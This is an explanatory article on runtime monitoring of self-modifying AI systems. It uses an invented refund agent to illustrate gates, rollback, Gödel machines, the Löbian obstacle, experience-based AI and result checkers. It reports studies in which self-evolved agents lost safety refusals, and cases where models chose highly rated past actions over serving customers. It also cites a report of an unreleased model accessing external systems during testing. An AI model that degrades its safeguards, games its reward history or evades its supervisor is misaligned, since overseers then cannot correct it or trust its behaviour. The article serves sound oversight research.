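# Runtime monitoring of self-modifying systems

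## The changing component, the required property and the supervisor

A self-modifying system changes its own code, weights, written instructions, memory or tools while it is in use. In runtime monitoring, a separate program keeps testing whether the system still has the properties its operators require, and can hold back or reverse a change that breaks them.

Self-modifying programs predate language-model agents. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how software vendors use self-modifying code to hinder reverse engineering and virus writers use it to avoid detection. It also counts genetic algorithms, which tune a program's settings by trial and selection, as a common form of self-improvement. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a request, chooses actions such as running a command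 or issuing a payment, receives the results and continues. Many such agents now carry lessons from one task to the next. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 coding products with a documented way of making lasting changes to themselves, though one entry is based partly on announced features.

### What a system can change about itself

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. A system changes its own weights when it trains on material it generates. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) examines several methods, including Absolute-Zero, in which a single model alternates between inventing and solving coding tasks and learns from the results.

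Ordinary code, often called the harness, surrounds the model and controls what input it receives, which tools it may call and when it stops. Some agents edit that code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, a language model rewrites a coding agent's source code. The system then tests the variant on coding tasks and keeps an archive of variants to build on.

Written instructions, a file of plain-language rules that the model reads before it acts, are easier to change. Memory holds records of earlier work, such as a summary of a failed repair, which the agent looks up when a similar task arrives. Tools are small programs that the agent can call, and an agent that can write code can also write new ones. Live-SWE-agent writes new tools while it is fixing a software bug.

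Zhou and colleagues order these targets by depth, from memory and tools, through the harness, to the weights. A deeper change affects more decisions and is harder to trace and undo. One bad memory misleads only the tasks that retrieve it, whereas a bad stopping rule in the harness affects every task. Restoring an old set of weights discards everything the model has learned since, including what was useful. Of the 14 products in their catalogue, 13 change memory, skills or similar assets, three change the harness, and none publicly documents changing its weights in response to a customer's own code.

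*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as self-evolving only if it changes on the basis of its own experience, the change has a lasting effect on its behaviour, and the aim is better performance. Lasting effect is a useful test because it distinguishes an agent that writes "be brief" into its rule file, and so modifies itself, from one that only obeys a request to be brief. The aim matters less for monitoring, since an accidental change can break a requirement as easily as one meant to improve performance.

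### How a self-made change differs from a software update

Engineers write, test and release an ordinary update on a schedule they choose. According to Gao and colleagues, self-evolving agents differ in who has that control. Such an agent drafts changes itself from its own experience, and a change may take effect before anyone understands the reason for it. Products differ in how much of this they allow. Zhou and colleagues report that Google's Gemini CLI applies an extracted memory or skill only after the user approves it, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes its memory directly and lets the user inspect and edit it afterwards.

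Self-made changes can also take effect quickly. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a rule that the agent writes at one turn of a task can influence the next turn. Changes adopted this early are based on less evidence, because an agent that changes itself halfway through a task has seen only half of one task.

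Self-modifying systems can make too many changes for people to review, so the changes go unchecked unless a program checks them. Across 16 benchmark runs, the gate that Tayebati and colleagues built rejected 383 proposed rules after replaying past cases, and that count excludes the rules it accepted. Zhou and colleagues cite a far larger example, an agent network called EvoMap with more than 1.5 million shared assets. Agents never reused 98% of those assets, and over 84% of the approved ones had passed tests that checked nothing.

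Harmful changes can happen without an attacker. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, then measured how often it refused requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. This result comes from one agent on one benchmark, but the strategies were about fixing bugs, and a reviewer who judged them by how well they did that would have had no reason to check refusals.

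### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that uses a language model whose weights never change. This example and its figures are invented. The agent reads a rule file at the start of each conversation, and can then look up orders and pay refunds. After a conversation, it may rewrite the rule file.

The shop has two requirements:

- The agent must never pay a refund above 100 dollars without a recorded approval from a member of staff.
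- The agent must resolve at least 95% of ordinary requests correctly.

Shao and colleagues describe a similar danger, using the example of a service agent whose memory links refunds to happy customers, so it starts offering refunds nobody requested. They tested the mechanism with 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each containing a handwritten history of past actions and customer feedback. Leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past ratings over the one that served the customer or the business in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the result shows that a misleading memory can steer a capable model, but not how often such memories form in real use.

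In the refund agent, the *component* is the agent together with its rule file, the part of the shop's system that changes while in use. A *change* is one modification of the component, here one edit to the rule file, and each edit produces a new version. The *supervisor* is a separate program that tests the component and decides which changes stay in force. The agent must have no way to edit the supervisor. Tayebati and colleagues put their scoring program, gate, stored cases and record of accepted rules outside the reach of the agent's tools. They also assume that the agent does not try to get around this arrangement, and an operator who copies the design makes the same assumption.

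A *required property* is a condition that the component must meet after every change. The refund limit is an exact property of each run, meaning each conversation from start to finish, so one unapproved payment of 101 dollars breaks it. The 95% figure is a statistical property of a version, so a single wrong answer doesn't break it and is only weak evidence about it. Before the figure means anything, the shop must decide which requests count as ordinary and who judges whether an answer is correct, and the judging is difficult to settle. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that the goals people set for agents, such as "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately", are partial and depend on context, whereas classical software testing relies on someone being able to state the correct output.

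When the agent rewrites its rule file, the new version is the *candidate* and the version now serving customers is the *incumbent*. The *gate* is the rule the supervisor uses to accept or reject the candidate. An accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent; otherwise the current one stays.

A *regression* is something the component did correctly before a change and does incorrectly after it. For example, the agent might add a rule to skip the order number when a customer sounds upset. Upset customers then get faster answers, but some get a refund for the wrong order. Such trades are common in practice. Of the 383 rules that the gate of Tayebati and colleagues rejected on replay, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged a case that had worked. Some of the 211 may be noise, because agents behave differently between runs and the researchers did not check whether a second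 replay would give the same verdict. Even so, a gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

An operator can look for evidence about a required property in three places, and they differ in which runs they cover.

A proof is a mathematical argument, made before the program is used, that no possible run of the program, or of a model of the program, breaks the property. Proof is appealing for a self-modifying system because it would establish that the property holds, at least until the next change.

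Testing means running the component on a finite set of chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. A failed test proves that the component handles that input incorrectly, but passing tests don't establish how it handles untested inputs.

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a *monitor* as a device that reads a finite *trace*, the recorded sequence of what the system did, and yields a verdict. Researchers do not agree on how runtime monitoring differs from runtime verification, according to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*. A monitor needs no model of the system's internals, which makes it suitable for a language model that nobody can describe exactly. However, monitoring covers only the runs that happen, so it gives no verdict on conversations that have not taken place.

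A monitor can check the shop's refund limit with a short program, because the trace of a conversation contains the payment, the amount and any approval. No monitor can determine from one conversation whether the version meets the other requirement, resolving 95% of requests. To measure that, the supervisor needs many runs and a *checker*, a program that checks whether each result is right.

Leucker and Schallhart expected monitoring to matter most for systems that adapt, because their behaviour changes over time and is hard to analyse beforehand. But when Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating agentic systems, they found only 14 mainly about whether a result stays valid over time, compared with 105 mainly about behaviour. Their count does not measure the quality of the work.

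### Failure rate, false acceptance and false rejection

The *failure rate* of a version is the probability that it breaks the requirement on a randomly chosen customer request. The shop tolerates a failure rate *f* of up to 5% on ordinary requests, but no breaches of the refund limit.

The supervisor cannot observe *f*, only test results, which can lead to two kinds of error. The gate makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a change that breaks the requirement, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a change that meets the requirement.

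Suppose the gate runs each candidate on 100 randomly drawn ordinary requests and accepts it if at least 95 come out right. If the requests are independent, a candidate with failure rate *f* passes with probability

P(at most 5 failures) = Σ C(100, k) · f^k · (1 − f)^(100−k), summed over k = 0, …, 5.

A candidate with a true failure rate of 8% should be rejected, but it passes about 18% of the time. One with a true failure rate of 4% should be accepted, but the gate rejects it about 21% of the time. If the shop required 98 correct answers out of 100, the 8% candidate would pass only about 1% of the time, but the 4% candidate would be rejected 77% of the time and the agent would hardly ever improve. Moving the bar reduces one error but increases the other, while testing on more requests can reduce both. With 1,000 requests and a bar of 950 correct answers, the 8% candidate passes less than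 once in a thousand attempts and the 4% candidate is rejected about 5% of the time.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two errors formally. Its gate is a function V(p, q) that equals 1 when it approves replacing program p with program q, and J is the true quality of a program, which may be impossible to compute. The gate is *sound* if V(p, q) = 1 always implies J(q) > J(p), so it makes no false acceptances. It is *complete* if J(q) > J(p) always implies V(p, q) = 1, so it makes no false rejections. This standard requires an edit to improve the program, which makes it stricter in one respect than the shop's. An edit that changes nothing important fails it, but would pass the shop's standard if the incumbent already met both requirements.

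A gate that rejects every modification is sound, but it turns the agent back into fixed software, which is a reasonable choice for some organizations.

### Once through the loop

On Monday the refund agent handles three complaints about late parcels and does badly on all of them. It *proposes* a change, a new line in the rule file: if a parcel is more than a week late, refund the full price at once. The supervisor stores this version as the candidate, and the incumbent goes on serving customers. (Some designs are less strict. Tayebati and colleagues let a candidate rule influence the agent while they measure its effect, and withhold only its permanence.)

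The supervisor then *tests* the candidate by running both versions on the same 100 requests, with a dummy payment system so that no money moves. The robot-control experiments in *Learning to Compose* (2026) similarly start the old and new code from matched situations, under limits that stay fixed for the whole round. Some of the shop's 100 requests are *protected cases*, which earlier versions handled correctly and the supervisor reruns to catch regressions. The incumbent gets 95 requests right and the candidate 97. No protected case gets worse, and the monitor detects no refund above 100 dollars without approval.

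So the gate accepts the candidate, which becomes the incumbent. It was admitted with a score of 97, but it might well score lower on a fresh set of requests.

From then on the supervisor *watches*. On Thursday a customer writes about a late parcel worth 240 dollars. The agent follows its new rule and orders a full refund with no approval on record, and the monitor reports a violation. Monday's decision was a false acceptance. Every late parcel in the 100 test requests had cost less than 100 dollars, so no test had brought the new rule into conflict with the refund limit.

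Now the supervisor has to *undo* the change. It puts the new rule in *quarantine*, where it cannot affect customers while somebody examines it, and performs a *rollback* to Monday's rule file. It also searches the traces since Monday for other large refunds and adds an expensive late parcel to the test requests. The monitor can stop the 240-dollar transfer only if it sits in front of the payment system. If it reads the log afterwards, the money has already been sent, and restoring the old rule file will not bring it back.

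## Proof before a change or evidence after it

The refund agent's bad rule passed its tests because none of them included an expensive late parcel. A proof covers every case its premises describe, tested or not, so a system that changed itself only after proving the change good might avoid this kind of error. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a detailed design for such a system.

### How a Gödel machine works

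A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a computer that may rewrite any of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formulas can refer to themselves. The machine starts with two programs. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for rewrites it can prove useful.

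"Useful" means useful by a *utility function*, a formula that the designer supplies. The typical one is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the full contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t.

The searcher needs premises before it can prove anything about this quantity, and the designer writes them into the machine as axioms:

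- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation alters the memory.
- Reward axioms give the cost of computing and acting, and fix which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine. They can be loose (the world follows some computable probability distribution) or strict (the world is fully predictable).
- Initial-state axioms describe the machine's own starting software. This isn't circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.
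- Utility axioms state the goal, and a further set supplies ordinary arithmetic, probability and rules for handling strings of symbols.

The searcher then runs many small programs, called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line using only six fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow, so a finished proof needs no separate verification. A third instruction reads part of the memory and adds what it finds, with a time stamp, as a theorem, so even this design takes in some evidence at run time. Schmidhuber includes it because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

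Alongside each proof the searcher keeps a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs it only when the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

A checking routine confirms that there is still time before t₁, sets a bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. Nothing else can set that bit or start switchprog. Switchprog may then overwrite everything except a few areas reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. A change therefore requires a proof of the target theorem, but the check for that proof is inside the component, and an accepted change can replace it.

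The proof has to show which utility is larger, but it doesn't have to calculate either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

### What the guarantee covers

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", in the sense that it is better than waiting for the machine's own searcher to find something else. It isn't necessarily the best program anyone could write. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. A proof that switching now is worth more therefore covers all of those alternatives.

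The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. Consistency is not enough to protect the shop, because the guarantee is reliable only if the axioms are also true. Suppose one axiom is "every late parcel costs less than 100 dollars". This is consistent with the shop's other axioms but false, and the agent could use it to prove that Monday's rule never breaks the refund limit.

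The proof also concerns utility, which may differ from the required property. An agent that maximizes expected reward can provably gain from a rewrite that pleases most customers but occasionally pays 240 dollars without approval. The design allows other utility functions, including ones based on the worst case, so a designer who foresaw this problem could choose one that rules it out.

Finally, the machine has to reject every improvement it cannot prove, which for a gate is a false rejection. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limited time and memory put many more proofs out of reach. Schmidhuber answers that humans can't do much either where no proof exists, but humans can run the new program and see how well it does. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, also tests changes by running them and requires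 no proof.

### The case against relying on proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, co-wrote one of the sharper critiques of proof-based self-modification. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) gives three reasons not to trust the proofs this approach relies on.

A proof shows that a system will do its job if certain axioms hold. The real world is so complex and partly hidden that these axioms will always be idealized, inaccurate and incomplete. When the system meets a situation outside them, the proof no longer predicts what the system will do. The paper concludes that such proofs are "worthless" for the system's role in its environment.

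That conclusion is too strong as a general claim. It fits the shop's 95% requirement well, since nobody can write axioms for what customers will ask or for what counts as a correct answer to an upset customer. But it fits the refund limit badly, because whether the payment code can release more than 100 dollars without a recorded approval depends on that code and the computer running it, and hardly at all on customers.

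The next reason is that useful proofs are hard to find. Either the designers supply very powerful axioms, which takes great foresight, or the machine must run a search that would probably take too long to finish. In Schmidhuber's analysis, the initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability fixed in advance. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique of length l can get probability K^(−l). If that technique alone would produce the proof in f steps, the whole search needs on the order of f · K^l steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because K^l doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But with ten instructions and a technique 20 instructions long, K^l is 10²⁰, and a proof that the technique alone would produce in a millisecond could take some three billion years to find.

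A Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the replacement. The designer can also start with a better searcher, since the optimality theorem holds for any searcher. So this objection is about how much computation the proof search takes, and better methods of finding proofs would weaken it.

The remaining reason is a theorem of logic, and faster computers don't help with it.

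### The Löb obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor built on the same principles as itself, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor.

Suppose the refund agent wants to install a successor. Both make a change only when a formal system T proves that the change is safe. The agent would like to approve the successor once, without examining every change it might ever make. Its reasoning would go like this:

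1. The successor will make a change only if T proves "this change is safe".
2. If T proves "this change is safe", then the change is safe.
3. So every change the successor makes will be safe.

Step 2 is difficult because the agent also reasons in T, so T must prove step 2 about itself for every possible change. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out for any useful T. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. If T could prove step 2 for every change, it would therefore prove every change safe, including one that deletes the refund limit. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) also explains that a proof system can prove its own reliability on a statement only if it already proves that statement.

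To prove Löb's theorem, let □φ mean "T proves φ" and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". The next steps take place inside T. If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ. T also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proofs. T therefore proves φ, and by the starting assumption φ is true. This shows that if T proves ψ, then φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ. Therefore T proves □ψ, and φ follows.

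The obstacle is hard to avoid because the argument assumes very little about T. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the same conditions, and that they become inconsistent once they allow sentences like ψ. Many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use those logics.

An agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true". An agent using T₁ can approve a successor using T₀, because T₁ assumes the step that T₀ cannot prove about itself. But each successor must then use a weaker system than the agent that approved it, so an agent that starts ten levels above T₀ can hand over ten times before the levels run out. Steunebrink and colleagues are referring to this when they write that such systems progressively lose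 trust in their future selves.

Schmidhuber writes that when a Gödel machine proves its target theorem, it automatically proves that the proposed rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. The theorem does claim this, but if the new software will go on accepting rewrites based on its own proofs, the machine may need to assume that those proofs are true in order to prove the theorem.

### Proposed ways round it

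Some proposals narrow what the agent has to approve. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes between affirming every judgement a successor might make, which Löb's theorem obstructs, and accepting its judgement about a particular action, which is easier. The second is enough if the successor may only think and the original agent keeps control of actions. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

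Other approaches also require proof of facts about the environment, which an online shop, for example, does not have about its customers. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a result that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic, convenient facts about their environment. It shows that causal graphs, which are diagrams of which events influence which others, meet this condition when they have a particular structure.

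Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two systems that avoid the obstacle while keeping a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

The agent can also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents do tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises the related possibility of a program that revises a numerical estimate as it reads arguments, without presenting anything as proved. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such a program from trusting itself, but investigating this properly requires a clearer picture of how the program would work.

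This theory is about idealized agents. For someone running a refund agent, the move to probabilities is probably the most useful part, because it is close to what a testing supervisor already does. The supervisor examines each version separately and never has to prove that everything the agent approves is safe, though some of its verdicts will be wrong.

### Changes on trial: experience-based AI

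Before he designed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on the success-story algorithm, which relies on evidence gathered after a change. His later paper, also titled *Gödel Machines*, contrasts the two. The algorithm lets a learner modify itself freely, and from time to time it undoes changes that have not been followed by faster reward. If an agent earned 12 points an hour after one change and only 9 an hour after the next, the algorithm would undo the later change. It measures reward up to the moment of the check, so a change gets credit for later improvements that it made possible.

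Steunebrink and colleagues develop this idea into a class of systems they call *experience-based AI*, or EXPAI. An EXPAI system stores its knowledge in *granules*, very small pieces that can predict what will happen next or propose a step towards a goal. It learns by adding and deleting granules. According to Steunebrink's *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), each change must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

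Small changes are easier to judge. If performance drops after one small addition, that addition is the likely cause, and the system can remove it without losing much else. When a change bundles twenty edits, the system has to keep or reject the good and bad ones together. Changes made by training a model's weights are especially hard to separate, since a single round can alter a great many numbers at once and no individual number corresponds to a rule that somebody could remove. But even a small edit can have a large effect, as the refund agent's one-line late-parcel rule did.

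Additive changes preserve earlier knowledge, so the system can fall back on it. If a system overwrites an old rule that later proves right, it has no copy to restore. An added rule can still damage cases that the old rules handled well, as Tayebati and colleagues found. An EXPAI system also can't just keep adding knowledge, because its memory would fill up, so it compresses reliable granules into more general ones and may even compile them into machine code. Each compression replaces several small tested pieces with a larger new one, so the first two conditions are most likely to fail at this step.

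Most of the safety comes from requiring that changes be tentative. A new granule starts with very low confidence, and it can make predictions but not influence actions. It gains influence only as its predictions come true. The refund agent's new rule would have begun by predicting which customers a full refund would satisfy, without moving any money. Without this stage, the system learns that a change is bad only from the harm it does. Even with this stage, a rule can correctly predict that a 240-dollar refund will please the customer and still break the refund limit. Steunebrink and colleagues also distinguish preserving useful knowledge from avoiding forbidden acts. To avoid forbidden acts, they require the system to simulate the effects of each goal it sets itself and compare them with its requirements before acting.

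Because granules are rated over time, a granule keeps its influence only while its predictions keep succeeding. If the rating happened only once, at the start, a rule that suited the Christmas rush would still be in force in March. But ratings come from events, so rare events produce few of them. If one late parcel in 50 costs more than 100 dollars, there is about a 36% chance that a rule's first 50 late parcels include no expensive ones. The rule would then reach high confidence without being tested on expensive parcels, the case that matters most.

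Because changes are revertible, the system can act on its ratings and delete a granule that does badly. Otherwise, it could only record the decline. Older granules are harder to delete because later ones may depend on them. The success-story algorithm deals with this by backtracking, removing recent changes before older ones.

Steunebrink and colleagues argue that a system built this way will improve itself without searching for proofs. Their argument assumes that the world has regularities the system can exploit and is "not too deceptive and adversarial", especially early on, when a teacher should be present. Experience-based AI therefore relies on an unproved premise, just as the Gödel machine relies on its environment axioms. Customers who discovered the late-parcel rule, for example, could violate this premise by falsely reporting late parcels. Each fraudulent claim would end with a satisfied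 customer and raise the rule's rating.

The paper relies on regular testing as well as on the system's construction. While the system grows, the people responsible for it must test it in tasks that push it close to breaking its constraints, and decide after each test whether to deploy it, teach it more or scrap it. They must also be able to revise the requirements as they learn, and the system must not be able to modify the part that generates its goals. These measures address a weakness in the Gödel machine, which would faithfully optimize a utility function that its designers had got wrong. The paper calls for the testing to be done before the system becomes capable of deception.

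The approach has at least one working implementation, a system called AERA. *Bounded Seed-AGI* (Nivel and colleagues, 2014) describes AERA as starting from a small amount of hand-written code and building models of itself and its environment as it gains experience. The 2016 paper, however, reports no experiments that would settle whether the system's changes stay safe over a long life.

### Where proof still works

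Defenders of proof can accept much of this and aim to prove less. They can prove one property of one part of an agent, rather than that the whole agent will do well in the world.

Proof-carrying code is the standard example of requiring proof before a program runs. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula considered a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory the program may touch. The program arrives with a formal proof that it follows the policy, and a small checker on the receiving computer verifies that the proof is valid and matches the program. The program runs only if both checks pass. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one mostly means confirming each step mechanically.

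This greatly weakens two of the objections. Whoever proposes a change must find its proof, and if nobody finds one, the current program stays in place. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle either, because the checker never has to approve a successor as a whole. It stays the same while the programs change, and it checks a new proof each time. A shop could require such a proof for every new tool the refund agent writes, showing that the tool cannot reach the payment system without passing the approval check.

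An even simpler way to enforce the refund limit is to put a short program between the agent and the bank that refuses any payment above 100 dollars unless it finds a valid approval. The shop could prove that program correct once. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's rule file, so it holds for Monday's version, Thursday's and every later one. It does assume that all payments go through the program and that the agent cannot forge an approval, but both assumptions are far easier to check than an axiom about customers. Steunebrink and colleagues themselves accept that it may be possible to formally verify parts of an experience-based system.

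The payment program is far simpler than the agent, yet it keeps the agent within the limit. This is a counterexample to Steunebrink's claim, in his 2017 talk, that a controller must be at least as powerful as whatever it controls. He concludes from that claim that humans will be able to control much more powerful AI systems only by getting them to control themselves. The claim is more plausible for harms that don't have to pass through any single point, such as the agent persuading a member of staff to approve a refund that the customer shouldn't get.

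*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious programme. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The model can include probabilities, so the proof may establish a bound on the chance of harm. The proposal responds to the complaint about false axioms by putting the assumptions where experts can inspect and criticize them, but the assumptions may still be false. A model of the shop that wrongly assumed late parcels are always cheap would still yield a valid proof, but the proof wouldn't apply to the real shop. An operator would therefore want to keep monitoring, to compare the model's predictions with events.

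### An argument before training continues

Safety-critical industries have long had to decide whether a system is safe enough when nobody can prove it. One of their tools is the *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. A safety case can combine proofs and test results. The shop's case might claim that the agent will not pay large refunds without approval, citing the proof about the payment program and an inspection showing that there is no other route to the bank. It would cite test scores for the 95% requirement.

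OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for a structured argument before training continues, so the requirement applies earlier than deployment. Events that summer had given the company a reason to examine training. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful actions, while it strengthened its safeguards.

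A safety case requires less than the Gödel machine's proof, because its conclusion is only "acceptably safe" and people judge whether the argument holds. It requires more than a gate that checks only a test score, because someone has to explain why the score is relevant. Self-modification makes a safety case harder to keep valid. If the argument relies on the contents of Monday's rule file, it no longer applies once the agent rewrites that file. The shop would have to base its argument on things the agent can't change, such as the payment program and the supervisor's tests, or write a new case for every version.

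## Programs that check another program's results

A team that cannot prove its agent correct can still check each result the agent produces. In the late 1980s, computer scientists developed a theory of such checks for programs that compute mathematical functions. The theory gives strong guarantees that hold no matter who or what wrote the program.

Checking a result is often much simpler than finding it. For example, a program can check a claimed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Rerunning the program that produced the result is a poor check. It may expose a temporary hardware fault, but a bug will usually produce the same wrong answer again.

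### What a program checker guarantees

Manuel Blum proposed the approach, and he and Sampath Kannan described it in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989; journal version 1995).

Let π be a computational problem, such as multiplying two matrices, and let π(x) be the correct output for input x. Let P be any program offered as a solution to π, provided it halts on every input. A program checker for π is a program C that receives an input I and a confidence level k. It makes random choices, and it may run P on other inputs as well as on I. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition, which sets two conditions:

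- If P(x) = π(x) for every input x, then C outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P(I) ≠ π(I), then C outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the definition allows C to output either verdict. Both would be true, because CORRECT means only that the result P(I) is right, and BUGGY means that the program P is wrong on at least one input.

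A CORRECT verdict therefore applies to one result, not to the program as a whole. Suppose a program multiplies matrices wrongly only when one of them contains the number 7,919. It might receive CORRECT verdicts for years. When it eventually gets a matrix containing 7,919 and returns the wrong product, a checker with k = 20 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. The user can rely on a result the checker marks CORRECT without knowing whether the program is right in general.

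The requirements so far allow C to solve π itself with a correct program and compare answers. Kompella and Adleman rule this out by requiring C to run much faster than any program for π, not counting the time P takes when C runs it. This saves computation and makes C somewhat independent of P, because a checker that fast cannot solve the whole problem again and so cannot go wrong simply by repeating P's method.

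### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check for matrix products that is short enough to work by hand. A program receives two square matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, which should equal AB. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two always agree.

Take these matrices, written row by row:

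A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50].

Suppose the program returns C = [19 22; 43 51], with the last entry wrong. There are four equally likely choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error escapes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error escapes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

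The error escapes in two cases out of four, and no wrong product of any size can do better than that. The lecture notes *Randomization* give a short proof. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some entry that isn't zero, say the one in row i and column j. The error escapes only if Dr is zero throughout, so row i of Dr must be zero:

dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0.

Once every entry of r except rⱼ is chosen, the other terms add up to a fixed number, and at most one value of rⱼ can cancel it. Since rⱼ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance that it does is at most 1/2.

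Each further round uses a new random vector r, so a wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds. Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis*, note that choosing the entries of r from a larger range makes each round more likely to catch an error. If the entries are drawn from a number system with d elements, the bound for each round falls to 1/d.

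The test saves no work on two-by-two matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test need at most 60 million. The advantage over faster methods is smaller. Alexandrova and Lei cite one whose number of operations grows as n^2.3727, compared with n^2 for the test.

All of this depends on the program being unable to determine r before it produces C. A program that could determine that r would be (1, 0) could return the wrong matrix above and pass every time. *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, by Wasserman and Blum, proposes that checkers in real-time systems generate random bits in advance and store them. If the component being checked can modify itself, those bits would have to be stored where it cannot read them.

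### Running the program on questions of the checker's own

Freivalds' test uses only the program's result. Other checkers run the program again on related inputs and look for contradictions. The standard example is a checker for programs that decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. No known method for deciding this is guaranteed to be fast on every pair of large graphs, but a fast checker exists.

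Suppose P reports that graphs G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic. The checker marks one point of G₁, for instance by attaching a tail of extra points, then tries the same mark on each point of G₂ until P again reports that the graphs are isomorphic. It records that pair and moves on to the next point of G₁. If all of P's answers are correct, the recorded pairs form a complete relabelling, which the checker can confirm edge by edge. If the relabelling fails or the checker can't find a match for some point, at least one of P's answers was wrong.

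If P reports that the graphs are not isomorphic, the checker has no relabelling to inspect. Instead, the checker flips a coin to pick G₁ or G₂, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph to make H, and runs P on G₁ and H. If the two original graphs differ, a correct program reports a match exactly when the coin picked G₁. If P was wrong and they are isomorphic, H is equally likely to have come from either, so P's output agrees with the coin only half the time, and in all of 20 rounds with probability below one in a million.

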